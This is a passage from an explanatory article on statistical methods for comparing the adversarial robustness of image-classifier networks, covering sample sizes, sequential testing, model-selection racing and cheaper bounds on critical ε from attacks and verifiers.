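However, net_256x4 has the highest minimum of the twelve networks on these test images, and the best of twelve results is weaker evidence than a single result. Multiplying by twelve to allow for this gives about 7%.

The 2025 paper may have swapped the names, or it may have used the training images, since it mentions 1,000 images of each kind and doesn't specify which it redrew. A swap would not affect the sample sizes, which depend on how far apart the networks are, not on which one is ahead. But anyone choosing between these networks by the 2025 ranking should first recalculate the margins from the published data.

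### Why 100 or 200 images is not a general rule

Three networks make only three pairs. The networks in one pair were equally robust, so the figures of 100 and 200 come from the other two pairs, both of which include net_256x4. That is also the only one of the twelve networks for which Bosman and colleagues had rejected the log-normal shape. The log-normal method's success there is encouraging, but two comparisons that share a network are weak evidence for a general rule. The authors call for tests on more networks.

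The number of images needed depends mostly on the ratio between the two networks' margins. The table gives rough sample sizes for an 80% chance that the two 95% intervals don't overlap. It assumes that each network's margins are log-normal, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, and that each network is tested on a different random set of images.

| Higher margin divided by lower margin | Log-normal fit, images per network | Ranked values, images per network |
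|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 90 | 180 |
| 1.25 | 310 | 590 |
| 1.1 | 1,700 | 3,200 |
| 1.05 | 6,500 | 12,200 |

The study's figures of 100 and 200 match the first row, where one margin is 1.5 times the other. When the margins differ by 10%, even the log-normal fit needs 1,700 images per network.

The ranked values may need more than 200 images even for the networks in the study. Kielhöfer's intervals from about 1,000 images are 0.008 wide, and 0.002 of that comes from the spacing of the tested radii. At 200 images, the remaining 0.006 would grow to about

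0.006 × √(1,000 / 200) ≈ 0.013

The midpoints of the intervals for net and net_256x4 are only 0.008 apart, so two intervals of this width would usually overlap. The 2025 paper says 200 images is the minimum for a reliable answer, but it doesn't specify what success rate counts as reliable.

For the same 80% chance of ranking the two networks, a 95% interval for the difference between their log margins needs about 40% fewer images than a separate interval for each network. Testing both networks on the same images can reduce the number further.

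### Adding images until the intervals separate

Nobody knows the ratio between two margins in advance, so Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend measuring a few critical ε values, calculating the intervals, and adding images until the intervals no longer overlap. This saves computing, because only networks with similar margins need large samples.

But every check is another chance to declare a false winner. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that if there is no real difference, a researcher who runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data will find a "significant" one about 19% of the time.

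Waiting for the intervals to separate is a stricter criterion, so the error grows more slowly with repeated checks. In large samples, a single check gives a false winner about 0.6% of the time, and ten evenly spaced checks give one about 3% of the time. But if the checks begin at 10 images and use the printed rank rule, the first check alone has an error of 21%. If two networks are exactly equal and the researcher never stops adding images, the intervals will eventually separate by chance.

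The 2025 experiment reports how often the intervals separate at each sample size. A researcher who checks repeatedly as the sample grows, and stops at the first separation, needs to know how often a false winner appears at any of the checks, which the experiment didn't measure.

A simple solution is to decide beforehand when to check. A researcher could check at 100, 200, 400 and 800 images and use 98.75% intervals each time, which keeps the total error below 5%. If the intervals still overlap at 800, the result is "undecided". If the researcher stops early, the measured difference is likely to be too large, because the intervals are most likely to separate when chance has exaggerated the gap.

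### Racing many networks

Adding images step by step saves even more when there are many networks, because the weak ones can drop out early. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, applied this idea to robust accuracy. König describes the method in detail in his 2025 thesis. The simplest version works as follows:

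1. Verify every remaining network on one more image.
2. Count the images on which each network has been proved robust so far.
3. Keep only the networks with the highest count.

This rule is drastic. With two networks, the first image on which they differ decides the race. Suppose A is robust on 95% of images and B on 90%, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that an image favours A alone is 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%, and the chance that it favours B alone is 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. B therefore wins the race with probability

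4.5 / (9.5 + 4.5) ≈ 32%

The paper compares this with F-Race, an established method that drops a network only after a statistical test finds it significantly worse than the best. It also proposes sorting the images so that each network starts with the ones it is most likely to fail on. The sorting uses the gap between the network's two highest scores on each unaltered image, which takes one run per image to compute. A small gap suggests the image is close to a decision boundary.

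The tests used 31 MNIST networks from ERAN and the first 100 test images, at ε = 0.04. Verifying every network on every image took 1,381 CPU hours. The simple race with sorted images took 12.8 hours, which is 108 times faster, and still picked a network with the highest score. On 27 CIFAR-10 networks it took 13 hours instead of 558. Without sorting, the simple race always picked a worse CIFAR-10 network.

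The MNIST race was fairly easy. Twelve of the 31 networks were robust on none of the images, so they were eliminated almost at once. Some others were robust on all 100, so no method could eliminate them. A network that passes 100 images can still fail on up to about 3% of digits, so the race can't show which of these networks is best.

The race also has a different goal from the robustness margin study. König judges the winner by its score on the same 100 images that the race uses. The result shows that racing can find the top scorer on those images with little computation, but it doesn't show that the winner would also lead on new digits. An unresolved instance counts as a failure, which favours networks that are easy to verify. For F-Race, König describes no correction for repeating the test after every image.

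Sorting the images makes it harder to draw conclusions about new digits. Each network's test starts with its own most doubtful images, so its score partway through is not an estimate of its robust accuracy, and the usual confidence intervals don't apply. A researcher could use the race to cut 31 networks down to two or three, then compare those on a fresh random sample.

Sorting also works only if images with a small gap in their scores tend to have a small critical ε. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls this property margin consistency and uses it to flag fragile images without an attack or a verifier. It studies robustly trained classifiers, so the property needs checking separately for networks with ordinary training, such as the twelve in the critical ε study.

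### Cheaper estimates of critical ε

A full search for critical ε takes about twelve queries to a complete verifier, but faster programs can narrow the range to be searched. A counterexample from an attack gives an upper limit, and a proof from an incomplete verifier gives a lower one. Kielhöfer and colleagues suggest trying their estimators with incomplete verifiers and expect that this could save a lot of computing time.

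The ranked-value method keeps its guarantee when lower and upper limits replace each image's exact critical ε. Using the lower limits can't raise the l-th lowest value, and using the upper limits can't reduce the u-th lowest. The lower end of the interval can therefore come from the incomplete verifier and the upper end from the attack. The interval gets wider, but it contains the true margin at least as often as before.

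Using only one kind of limit can rank two networks wrongly. If they have the same margin but an attack works less well on one of them, that network will look more robust. Incomplete verifiers instead favour the network with the tighter bounds. A paper by Aaron Berger and colleagues, from the same group as these studies, examines attack-based limits. Its code and networks are in ADA-research's *Robustness Estimation Experiments*.

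The gap between the two limits depends on the network. For each image, Bosman and colleagues compared the largest radius they proved robust with the smallest radius at which they found a counterexample. Among networks with ordinary training, the distributions of these two radii did not differ significantly for relu_4_1024, but they did for both convolutional MNIST networks, even though the verifier was complete and had an hour per query.

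The ranked-value method can also save time with a complete verifier, because it needs exact values only for the most fragile images. With 200 images, the upper end of the interval is the 17th lowest value, so the exact critical ε of the other 183 doesn't matter. A researcher could first run one query per image at a radius where about 25 images fail, then search only those 25. That takes about 200 + 25 × 12 = 500 queries instead of 2,400, and it avoids the searches on very robust images, which are often the slowest because they involve larger radii.
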